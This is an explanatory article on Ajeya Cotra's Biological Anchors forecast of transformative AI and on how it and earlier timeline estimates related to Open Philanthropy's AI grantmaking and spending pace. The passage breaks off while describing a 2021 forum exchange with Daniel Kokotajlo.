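# How the Biological Anchors Report Influenced Open Philanthropy's AI Grantmaking and Spending Pace

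## The funder and the 2020 forecast

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker that has mainly given away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its causes include the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, on which it has made grants since the mid-2010s.

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report titled "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors". It estimates when AI will change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarized the forecast as a roughly 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander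 called it the landmark forecast of its kind from those years. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's grants followed the forecast.

### Who recommends and who pays

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures, and rely on Open Philanthropy's staff to find uses for the money. Usually, a programme officer investigates a possible recipient and writes up the case, which senior colleagues approve or refuse. Open Philanthropy then recommends approved grants to Good Ventures, which pays them. Beliefs about AI can therefore affect both which grants staff recommend and how much money is released for AI overall.

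The time investigations take also affects what gets funded. In early 2021, Cotra answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited money. She wrote that grantmakers at Open Philanthropy tried not to assess large numbers of early-career applicants one by one, because each assessment took a lot of work and often led to only a small grant. They preferred investigations that could lead to a large grant, typically to a senior researcher or new professor who could go on to train younger people. Open Philanthropy ran some scholarships of its own but mostly left small grants to organizations such as EA Funds. Cotra was a researcher, not a grantmaker, and said that part of her answer was a guess at what her colleagues wanted.

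AI also competed for funding with the organisation's other causes, which included farm animal welfare, global health, scientific research and pandemic preparedness.

Open Philanthropy's opinion about AI mattered more because AI safety had few funders of similar size. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in the field. The $20 billion was available for all causes, so the figure does not show how much went to AI. Still, if Alexander was even roughly right, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy rejected had few comparable funders to approach. Against this background, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, later claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that mistaken beliefs about timing had been "in control of funding".

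### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is software that affects the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Cotra defined it more precisely as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, so it would then double every two and a half years.

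Open Philanthropy deliberately left what the software is like inside out of its definition. Many people in the field instead use the term artificial general intelligence, meaning a program that can do everything a person can do. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy wanted a term for what a philanthropist should care about, the upheaval, without first having to settle whether one program or thousands would cause it, or whether a machine can love. But the definition is vague because it rests on an effect on growth, which is hard to forecast directly.

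So Cotra made a narrower forecast of when a project could afford the computation to train a single AI model that, once copied widely, would be capable enough to set off the transition. Her example of a capable enough model was a "virtual human", able to do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. The transition could come earlier than the forecast, for instance if many specialised systems together had the same effect, or later, if the computation were affordable but the right training data did not exist.

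### Step 1: how much computation

The estimate begins with the computing power needed to match a human brain, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied separately. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation on decimal numbers. A brain has very roughly 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one operation. That gives roughly 10^15 operations per second, within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17.

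Cotra told Filan that this number was the most important in her forecast because all her estimates use it. Critics usually object that the brain is too mysterious for such a simple calculation and must do a lot of hidden computation inside its neurons. Cotra replied that synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so the inside of a neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the answer.

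She then assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times as large as the brain. She added a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because engineers' products tend to fall short of nature's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and resolve less, and solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves but cost far more to make. She took one order of magnitude off because the model would not have to do everything a human does.

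Running such a model was already possible in 2020. A Japanese supercomputer could perform 10^17 operations per second. The expense lies in training, in which a system adjusts itself over an enormous number of examples, and here Cotra had no single obvious comparison. She used six, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide to the draft on which Cotra herself gave detailed comments, lists the median for each:

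| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | A model with brain-like computation but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
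| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to be right. They add up to 90%, and she kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low. Epoch AI lists the short horizon at 15% and the long one at 20%, while Astral Codex Ten reverses the two figures. In both versions, the three brain-sized models together get 65%, so they have the most influence on the result.

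For these three, the sum is:

training computation = operations per subjective second × number of examples × effective horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words in ordinary reading. The number of examples comes from "scaling laws", which are measured patterns in how much data a neural network needs as it grows. The effective horizon length is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked at once. A game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to produce a win or a loss, and a student may work on a hard problem for an hour before checking the answer in the back of the textbook.

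With Cotra's other inputs, the requirement is about 10^30 operations multiplied by the horizon in seconds. The short band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 30 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^31 operations. The midpoints of the other two bands give 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37. All three results are within a factor of about three of the medians in the table. Cotra told Filan that the whole range for brain-sized models was very roughly 10^31 to 10^38.

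Horizon length accounts for most of that spread, and nobody had measured it for the tasks that matter. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers, that technical reviewers found horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis. The right value depends mainly on whether long tasks can be broken down into short ones. Writing an essay takes hours, but a model that has learned to add one good sentence to a half-finished essay can write the whole thing by repeating that step, so the short horizon applies. If running a scientific project cannot be broken down this way, training costs a hundred thousand times more.

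The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate computation directly, without first estimating model size. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra thought this far too low and raised it to the figure in the table, because human designs usually lag behind nature and existing systems had already used a lot of computation without transforming anything. For evolution, she assumed the typical ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode worm. In Alexander's version of the calculation, 10^20 animals each perform 10^5 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 operations.

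Cotra called the choice of weights the most subjective part of the work. She told Filan that weighting all six anchors equally gave a similar median but quite different odds of transformative AI in the next five or ten years. She gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because both would require machine learning to work differently from how it does now. She also gave less weight to any estimate that implied a transformative model was already cheap. She reasoned that if one cost a million dollars, somebody would surely have paid for it already, but she did not draw that inference at $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within a few years complained that this ruled out their view in advance, and she partly agreed.

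### Step 2: better algorithms

Everything so far assumes the methods of 2020, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so the requirement shrinks each year. Cotra's main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

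Cotra assumed slower progress than in image recognition, with the compute needed to train a transformative model halving every two to three years. Her reasoning, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that image recognition has a clear benchmark that many groups can work on directly. No one had ever trained a transformative model, so researchers couldn't tune their methods on one and would have to rely on gains from work on other tasks. She added that readers might well want to change the figure.

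She also set a limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor, though she admitted to Filan that she had almost nothing to base the limits on. They mattered less than the rate of progress because they take effect only after about 2060. When she set algorithmic progress to zero during the interview, her spreadsheet's probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell to 60%.

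### Step 3: cheaper hardware and larger budgets

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. That was faster than the recent trend, but she expected new chips to restore the older pace. Hardware had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she guessed it would improve by about six more before levelling off.

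This step also requires an estimate of how much someone would pay for a training run. The most expensive run to date, for DeepMind's StarCraft program, had cost a little over a million dollars. Cotra projected that spending would continue its recent rapid growth to reach a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height. Some readers told her that the ceiling was absurdly high, and others that a rational investor would spend more on such a technology.

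### Step 4: the year it becomes affordable

Suppose training the model requires 10^33 operations. At 2020 prices that would cost 10^16 dollars, far more than the world's annual output. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years and better hardware halves the price per operation at the same rate, the cost halves every 15 months and falls to about $150 billion by 2040. If budgets double every two years from 2025, the largest project can spend about $180 billion by then. On these round numbers, the model becomes affordable in about 2040. If it requires 10^37 operations instead, spending reaches its ceiling before the model is affordable, which delays it until at least the mid-2050s.

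Cotra's spreadsheet does this for every year to 2100 and across the full range of requirements, about 22 orders of magnitude. With small adjustments, the share of the weighted range that is affordable in a given year is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by then.

The forecast assumes that some amount of computation within the biological range would be enough, meaning that researchers who suddenly had it could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Changing the other inputs cannot offset doubt about this assumption. Cotra told Filan that someone who gives it only a 10% chance will never get a probability above 10% from the forecast for any date this century.

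### The headline probabilities

"Biological Anchors" gives transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra included 2036 to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim that it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

Sources report these numbers differently. Epoch AI says the calculation reaches 50% in 2052. Cotra told Filan that it was 2053 and that she rounded it to 2050, which Epoch AI says was to avoid suggesting too much precision. In a January 2021 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she gave a probability of 12–15% by 2036 and a median of 2055. Karnofsky gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Most of the variation comes from rounding, and some comes from changes in Cotra's own opinion, which she said shifted from day to day around the calculated values. A three-year difference in the median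 matters little when the main input is uncertain by a factor of 10^22.

While talking to Filan, she read a figure of 20% for 2036 from her spreadsheet, and that figure is harder to reconcile with 15%. The discrepancy may arise because the public spreadsheet does not reproduce her results until the user enters her weights, as Alexander found.

Cotra thought the curve was too high for the next few years because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She thought it was too low for dates more than about fifty years away, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

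### Why it stayed a draft

Cotra released the work in a forum post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, with a link to a shared folder and a request for comments. She warned that the numbers were still in flux and that there might be mistakes. She also asked readers not to share the main charts on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not "reflect Open Phil's 'institutional view' yet".

The "yet" suggests that an official version was conceivable, but as of May 2021 Cotra had no date for one. She told Filan she had worked on the report for so long that she was sick of it, and that turning it into something Open Philanthropy could publish as its own view would take more changes and consultation than seemed worthwhile. Some people she respected also feared that a polished official report would catch the attention of someone in the technology industry, spread on Twitter and draw more investment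 into making AI more capable. Cotra was not much persuaded by this, but she took it into account.

The draft ran to 169 pages without its appendices, and Alexander found it odd to call a document of that size informal when it was likely to affect millions of dollars of grants. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a list of its staff's main writings on AI and put Cotra's report first in the section on timelines. The organisation says in a disclaimer on the same page that it has no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff and grantees often disagree about these questions.

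## How an arrival forecast changes the best rate of giving

A foundation that holds back a dollar this year can invest it and give away more later. In AI safety, the risk of waiting is that transformative AI arrives first and the money comes too late to do much. Other things being equal, a funder that expects transformative AI sooner should spend faster, but how much faster depends on several assumptions besides the forecast.

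### The last-dollar rule

Cotra worked on this problem at Open Philanthropy before and after writing her forecast. She described the organisation's approach in her January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder gives away should be its least valuable. An unplanned grant today takes money from the end of the plan, so its cost is whatever that last dollar would have bought. Each year the funder should therefore make every grant it finds that is worth more per dollar than the last dollar, and keep the rest of its money invested. The value of the last dollar becomes the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder approves a grant.

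An arrival forecast affects the bar for grants because it changes how many years the money has to last. For example, a fund with $10 billion that earns no interest and finds $200 million of excellent grants each year can spend everything on them over 50 years, so it should refuse anything worse. If AI arrives in ten years and money is useless afterwards, excellent grants absorb only $2 billion, and the other $8 billion must go to weaker grants or stay unspent. The last dollar then buys much less, so the funder should start accepting weaker applications at once.

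In February 2021 a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ajeya Cotra what she would fund with $10 billion from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random winner decides where it goes. She replied that there were not $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to support at that moment. She expected more and better ones in the medium term, so she thought it made sense to save the marginal dollar, "at least right now". She gave essentially the same reason for Open Philanthropy not giving everything away over the next few years.

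That answer fits the last-dollar rule, but it also assumes a medium term in which to spend the savings. Someone who expected transformative AI by 2025 could not have given it. However, Cotra did not mention her forecast in the reply, and she might have given the same answer if her median had been 2040.

### Putting a number on the last dollar

To apply the rule, a funder needs to estimate what its last dollar will achieve. For grants to help people alive today, Open Philanthropy could use GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, as a minimum for this estimate. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the recipients are roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, so a dollar does about 100 times as much good for them. So many people are this poor that Open Philanthropy could have given them all its money without returns falling much.

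A few years before the interview, Cotra had looked for something equally scalable that would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, known as existential risk. She chose biosecurity because laboratories and vaccine factories can absorb large sums, whereas AI safety consisted mostly of a few people thinking. The money would go to vaccines against whole families of viruses, rapid detection, faster drug design, and manufacturing and stockpiles. She assumed that the world would eventually learn to respond to a new pathogen within weeks even without this spending, and that the spending would make this happen several months or a year sooner, say in 2040 instead of 2041. The benefit would be avoiding some fraction of the existential risk from pathogens during the time gained.

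Dividing the cost by that small reduction in risk gave about $200 trillion per world saved, which Cotra put at less than two years of world output. At that rate, each hundredth of a percentage point reduction in risk would cost $20 billion, which would have used up all the money that Scott Alexander attributed to Open Philanthropy.

Cotra meant the figure as a conservative lower bound, since she thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. A lower bound is enough to reject a grant that does less good per dollar, but not to approve one that does more, because that grant may still be worse than the true last dollar. Cotra said the estimate did not change near-term spending plans. It was mainly meant to test whether the longtermist side, which covered AI and biosecurity, could use the entire fortune well.

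In early 2021 she began a better estimate focused on AI. She imagined ten projects that would each take a tenth of the money, rather than one enormous project. By May she told Filan that this had "turned out to be really hard". She was starting to list research projects she would like hundreds of people to work on instead, hoping the list might later lead to a better last-dollar figure. So in the months after the forecast came out, Open Philanthropy had a clear rule for AI spending but no good estimate of the last-dollar figure the rule depends on.

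### A worked example

The effect of the forecast itself is easiest to see in a deliberately crude calculation. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Open Philanthropy. Suppose that:

- money is useless once transformative AI arrives;
- savings grow 5% a year;
- grants are equally good in every year;
- the chance of arrival, if it has not happened yet, is the same every year.

A dollar saved for ten years grows to $1.63. If the median arrival date is 30 years away, there is a 79% chance that AI has not arrived after ten years. The saved dollar is then worth 0.79 × $1.63, or about $1.29 spent now, so the funder should save. If the median is five years away, that chance falls to 25% and the saved dollar is worth only about $0.41 spent now, so the funder should spend.

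The risk of giving too late balances the investment return when the median forecast arrival is about 14 years away, which corresponds to a yearly chance of arrival of just under 5%. If the yearly chance is higher, the risk outweighs the return.

Returns to a single year's spending diminish, so real funders do not face the example's literal choice between giving away everything immediately and giving nothing at all. Cotra gave the example of an organisation that can use $10 million a year for ten years but not necessarily $100 million in one year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assumed that results grow with research spending to the power 0.3, so doubling a year's spending raises its results by only 23%. On that assumption, ten yearly grants of $10 million achieve five times as much as a single grant of $100 million.

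With this one change to the example, the best plan is to give away a constant share of the remaining fund each year:

share = 1 − (1.05 × s)^(1/0.7) / 1.05

Here s is the chance of getting through a year without arrival. The table shows how the results vary with the median.

| Years until median arrival | Value of a dollar saved for ten years | Best share to give each year, with diminishing returns |
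|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 1.29 | 1.2% |

A funder with a five-year median forecast gives at about 13 times the rate of one with a 30-year median, but both give away some of their money in the first year and keep most of it.

### Changing the other assumptions

The example also treats a grant as a one-off purchase, but much AI safety money goes towards building a field, where the benefits of early spending can compound. If new researchers go on to supervise others, and the benefit of a training grant grows 10% a year, it multiplies 2.6 times in a decade while savings multiply 1.6 times. Spending early is then better even if the median arrival date is 30 years away. The delay between paying for someone's training and getting useful research does not by itself favour spending now, because a grant made in ten years would face the same delay.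 A funder that hopes to spend heavily later also needs a field large enough to use the money. However, no field can grow at 10% forever, and a small one may have too few senior people to supervise newcomers.

Funders have a reason to wait if they expect to know more later. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expected the most good opportunities about five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier than that, funders know less about what the technology will look like, fewer people want to work on it, and later events may undo what a grant achieves. Closer to arrival, other funders may have put in so much money that each extra dollar makes less difference. In the simple example, the break-even median would fall from 14 years to about nine if grants became 3% more effective every year, and rise to about 38 if they became 3% less effective every year, perhaps because other funders were taking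 the best opportunities.

Cotra's window would run from 2040 to 2045 if AI arrives in 2050, and from 2026 to 2031 if it arrives in 2036. A funder cannot observe the window directly, so it has to rely on a forecast or on warning signs. If it waits for the window and AI arrives early, it may not have spent the money by the time the window closes.

The best rate of giving also depends on what the fund invests in. Cotra told Filan that several of her friends had put extra money into AI and hardware companies because they might be taking AI more seriously than the market was. She had not done so herself, and she was unsure whether a median about 30 years away differed from the market's view. Such shares would also suit a safety funder because they pay most when AI is advancing quickly, which is when the money is most urgently needed. Suppose they grow 15% a year in the run-up to arrival, while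 an ordinary portfolio grows 5%. With a five-year median, a dollar saved for five years in these shares is worth about $1.01 spent now, compared with $0.64 in the ordinary portfolio. But the funder would have to sell before arrival, and the share prices might already reflect expectations of rapid progress.

Money may keep some value after AI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who choose a spending rate once per decade and care about the next two centuries. After AI arrives, they receive a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital. Each doubling of that capital therefore adds the same benefit, and saving too much is a smaller mistake than in the worked example.

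### Trammell's patient philanthropist

"Patience and Philanthropy", a paper by the economist Philip Trammell, had already presented a general model of when to give. It assumes a patient philanthropist, who cares almost as much about good done in the distant future as about good done today. Cotra explained to 80,000 Hours that the main forces are the growth of invested money by some percentage every year and the shrinking of opportunities to do good by some percentage, because other funders take them or because problems such as disease decline on their own. Further terms can account for learning from early grants and for the limit on how much an organisation can use in one year.

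Because all these rates are constant, the best policy is to give a constant fraction of the fund each year, as in the table above. If investment returns are high enough, the fraction is zero and the philanthropist saves indefinitely. If opportunities are disappearing quickly, the fraction is close to the maximum possible. In between, the philanthropist gives away part of the interest and does not spend the principal.

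Existential risk enters this kind of model as a discount on the future, because money saved for a year in which civilisation no longer exists is worth nothing. With a low constant discount, it is usually best to give slowly. But a constant discount is a poor fit for somebody who expects transformative AI at around a particular time, since the risk would then be concentrated in a few decades. Cotra said she expected the best longtermist plan to follow the rise and fall of existential risk rather than spend a constant fraction.

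### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model of this case, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in place of transformative AI. In their model, a single funder controls all the money available for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influencing the organisations developing AI. The unspent money earns a return.

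Spending adds to two stocks, research and influence. Research grows with spending to the power 0.3, and about 3% of it becomes obsolete each year. Influence grows with spending to the power 0.2 but fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, because influence over one company is worth less if another takes the lead. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook guessed that a unit of it would eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

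Together the two stocks determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so that early efforts barely help, later ones help a lot, and the gains then level off. The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well given the preparation done by then, and d is a discount for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Cook set d at 2% a year. He started the fund at $4 billion and assumed that it would grow 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest U.

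Cook and Corlouer ran this for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund per year, were roughly:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In every row, an earlier median means faster spending, but the size of the effect depends on how hard the problem is. Moving the median from 2050 to 2030 multiplies the spending rate by less than two if the problem is easy and by seven if it is hard. The S-shaped curve helps explain this. A funder with a hard problem and little time has to spend heavily to reach the steep part of the curve, but with more time it can let its savings grow and get there later.

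Cook and Corlouer estimated that people funding AI safety were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, less than every rate in the table. On these numbers, even somebody who accepted Cotra's 2050 median should have been spending faster. But slow spending mattered less with a later forecast. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised U by 12% to 39% with a 2030 median and by only 2% to 12% with a 2050 median.

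The two researchers acknowledged that their inputs were weak. The model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His estimates of the available money and its growth included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, more than half of the total he counted for the effective altruism movement. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the following month. In the model's sensitivity tests, a smaller starting fund and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, so the recommended rates were probably too high for the remaining funders. Even with slower growth, the best rate was still higher than the rate at which the community was spending.

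Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treated research that the funder does not pay for, especially if AGI is far off. If universities and companies will solve much of the problem anyway, the funder's timing matters less. The model also holds returns to spending constant over the years, although Cook and Corlouer noted that real funders lacked staff to vet applications and lacked projects that could absorb large sums. In the model, the funder also cannot delay AGI, for example by paying for work on regulation.

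A reader commenting on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought that a 2% yearly discount for catastrophes unrelated to AI was far too high. A lower discount would favour spending later. The reader also noticed that in all the results the heaviest effort came after the single most likely year of arrival, and asked whether this was absurd enough to discredit the model. The result is odd but not necessarily a mistake, because Cook and Corlouer used a skewed probability curve with a long tail of late dates, so AGI is more likely than not to arrive after its most likely year. If the money is also growing 20% a year, delaying part of the spending can be worth the risk. The objection does show how much the plan relies on that growth rate, the input that FTX's failure damaged most.

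### Why the early tail can matter more than the median

The examples so far describe a forecast by its median, but a funder deciding whether to hold a dollar for ten years needs to know the chance that AI arrives within those ten years. Two forecasts with the same median of 30 years can give very different chances. If one gives a 5% chance of arrival in the first decade, a saved dollar is worth 1.55 dollars spent now under the simple assumptions above, so saving is better. If the other gives 45%, the saved dollar is worth only 0.90 dollars, so spending now is better. Changing the median from 30 years to 60 would not affect this decision if the chance of arrival in the first decade stayed the same.

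Cotra's forecast gave a low probability of early arrival. Her 15% chance by 2036 works out at about 1% a year from 2020, and her 47% chance by 2050 implies a little over 3% a year after 2036. Both rates are below the break-even chance of just under 5%, so in the simplest version of the example her forecast favours saving in both periods. She told Filan that the most important threshold for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether there was a good case for a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years.

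Diminishing returns give early arrival more weight in the spending decision than its probability alone would. Money spent now can help whether AI comes in 2030 or 2060, while money saved for 2040 does nothing if AI comes in 2030. If AI comes early, few grants will have been made, so an additional one is worth more. Cook and Corlouer found cases in which a funder whose median forecast for AI's arrival is 2050 should still spend quickly, as a bet on earlier arrival. In these cases, research was a poor substitute for influence, and influence quickly faded or became expensive. They wanted this bet investigated further because funders can make it only now.

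Early arrival can also leave so little time that no amount of money would help. A funder who believes this may do better to prepare for later dates, even if early ones are more likely. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this was the best strategy only occasionally, and only when the discount rate was low and the chance of success started low but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation.

### Whether Open Philanthropy used a model of this kind

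In early 2021, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a colleague at Open Philanthropy was building a more complex variant of Trammell's model for a different part of its giving, the side that helps people alive today. The variant could include a spending deadline, which mattered because Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy could also compare future grants on that side with a well-studied benchmark from GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

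Cotra said that, for AI and other longtermist causes, staff were doing little modelling of how to spread spending over time and were mostly asking how much good the last dollar would do. In her 2021 accounts, she does not describe using her arrival probabilities to calculate a yearly AI budget. Cook and Corlouer published their model more than a year later and hoped that funders would use it, but did not report that Open Philanthropy had.

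Cotra also thought such a calculation would have had little immediate effect. The AI safety field was so small that Open Philanthropy was finding far fewer suitable grants than it wanted. A shorter forecast would have lowered the bar for new grants, but she thought the main limit on spending was a shortage of people working on the problems Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

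## What staff said the forecast would decide, 2016 to 2021

Four years before Cotra released her forecast, Open Philanthropy's staff were acting on a probability for transformative AI. In May 2016 the organisation announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

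Karnofsky said that without the figure, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it as highly as he was planning to.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why he chose 20 years. Philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it works by slowly building organisations and research fields, so he thought a funder should treat a 20-year window as "urgent". He also thought the stakes were far higher than in the US policy causes Open Philanthropy had explored, and that this more than made up for AI having only a 10% chance of mattering so soon.

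He had held back partly because he put significant weight on the argument that AI methods would change completely before the technology became dangerous, making any safety research done in 2016 irrelevant. That argument is weaker if the technology may be only 20 years away. He also said he changed his mind because conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that a lot of research was worth doing however long transformative AI took.

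The 2016 bet was mainly of senior staff time, which Karnofsky described as scarcer than money. He saw few grants ready to make and was unsure he would find any very large ones that year. Cotra similarly recalled to 80,000 Hours that the 10% probability had been an "important plank" in the case for having senior generalists spend so much time on AI. Grant totals for 2016 would therefore understate how much the probability mattered at first.

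Karnofsky did not want the forecast to determine the details of grants. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that relied on precise predictions. One of his main goals was to have more technically trained people thinking about the risks.

### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky did not base the figure on a calculation like Cotra's. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had made a short study of what was known about AI timelines from expert surveys and computing trends, but Karnofsky learned little from either. In the most useful survey, from 2014, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. This was consistent with his estimate, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

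He gave more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were fairly junior AI researchers and close friends of his. They and three other early-career researchers were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not look especially long. Many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the researchers' guesses implied a probability of at least 10%.

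Karnofsky said he could have settled on a much lower probability if there had been more open problems and they had been more varied, or if the advisers had given different odds. To show that he did not assign 10% to everything he could not rule out, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

Outsiders could not check most of this. Karnofsky acknowledged that his view rested on many undocumented conversations and that he could not expect to convince readers. He also worried about being in an echo chamber. His opinion still carried unusual weight because, as Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had designed its process to rely heavily on the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers when it chose causes and grants. His probability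 estimate is therefore better evidence of how Open Philanthropy reasoned than an executive's estimate would be at a foundation that decides by committee.

In a later note about the meaning of "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy called the 10% estimate "our view" and acknowledged that it was "very contentious". That wording is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's 2024 disclaimer of any institutional view. Before 2020, "at least 10% by 2036" was probably the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to an official forecast.

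### Checking a bet already made

By 2018 Open Philanthropy was planning to give away much more each year, and staff had to decide which causes would get most of the increase. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the timing of transformative AI was "basically the most urgent" of the factual questions that could affect that decision. The sooner it would arrive, the stronger the case for spending on AI rather than on other threats to the long-term future, and for spending on the long-term future rather than on people and animals alive today. Timing also affected the choice of tactics within AI, since some take much longer than others to pay off.

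Staff also wanted to defer less to Karnofsky's advisers. Cotra expected to write a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but complications kept coming up and the project grew into the 2020 report. The report was not fully independent of the conversations it was meant to check. Its central idea was to add the computation needed for training to older comparisons between computers and brains, and two of the advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, had already been working out how to do this in 2015 and 2016.

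Cotra had an internal draft by November 2019, ten months before the public release in September 2020. Colleagues could have used her results during those months, so comparing grants before and after the release may place some of the report's influence in the wrong period.

Her probability of 12–15% by 2036 was consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10%", but his figure was a deliberately cautious minimum. Several colleagues' best guesses were higher than hers. The research had lowered her own estimate from 20% or 25%, but it also left her "a little bit more freaked out". She had previously thought of AI, like a pandemic, as a sudden event that might or might not happen. Now she pictured an "onrushing tide" of ever more capable systems that would change the world long before the median date.

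If Open Philanthropy had set its AI budget in proportion to the latest probability of transformative AI, Cotra's result would have given some of her colleagues a reason to spend slightly less, but she did not describe anyone drawing that conclusion. In May 2021 she told Filan that, before she did the research, Open Philanthropy had been "interim betting on" a plausible chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, and that her report supported this.

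Filan asked Cotra what would have happened if she had found a plausible case for transformative AI arriving in 40 to 80 years but not in the next 30. She said Open Philanthropy's priorities would have changed more, with more money for slow-acting work such as education and less talk of AI in particular. The forecast could therefore have been an important test of the existing plan while changing few grants, because the result supported continuing that plan.

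### 2032 instead of 2050

In February 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own median was about 2032, asked Ajeya Cotra on the Effective Altruism Forum whether research on timelines was worth his time. He doubted that even persuading everyone to move their median from 2050 to 2032 would matter much, because people mostly choose what to work on by whether a problem is important, neglected and solvable, and whether they are suited to it.

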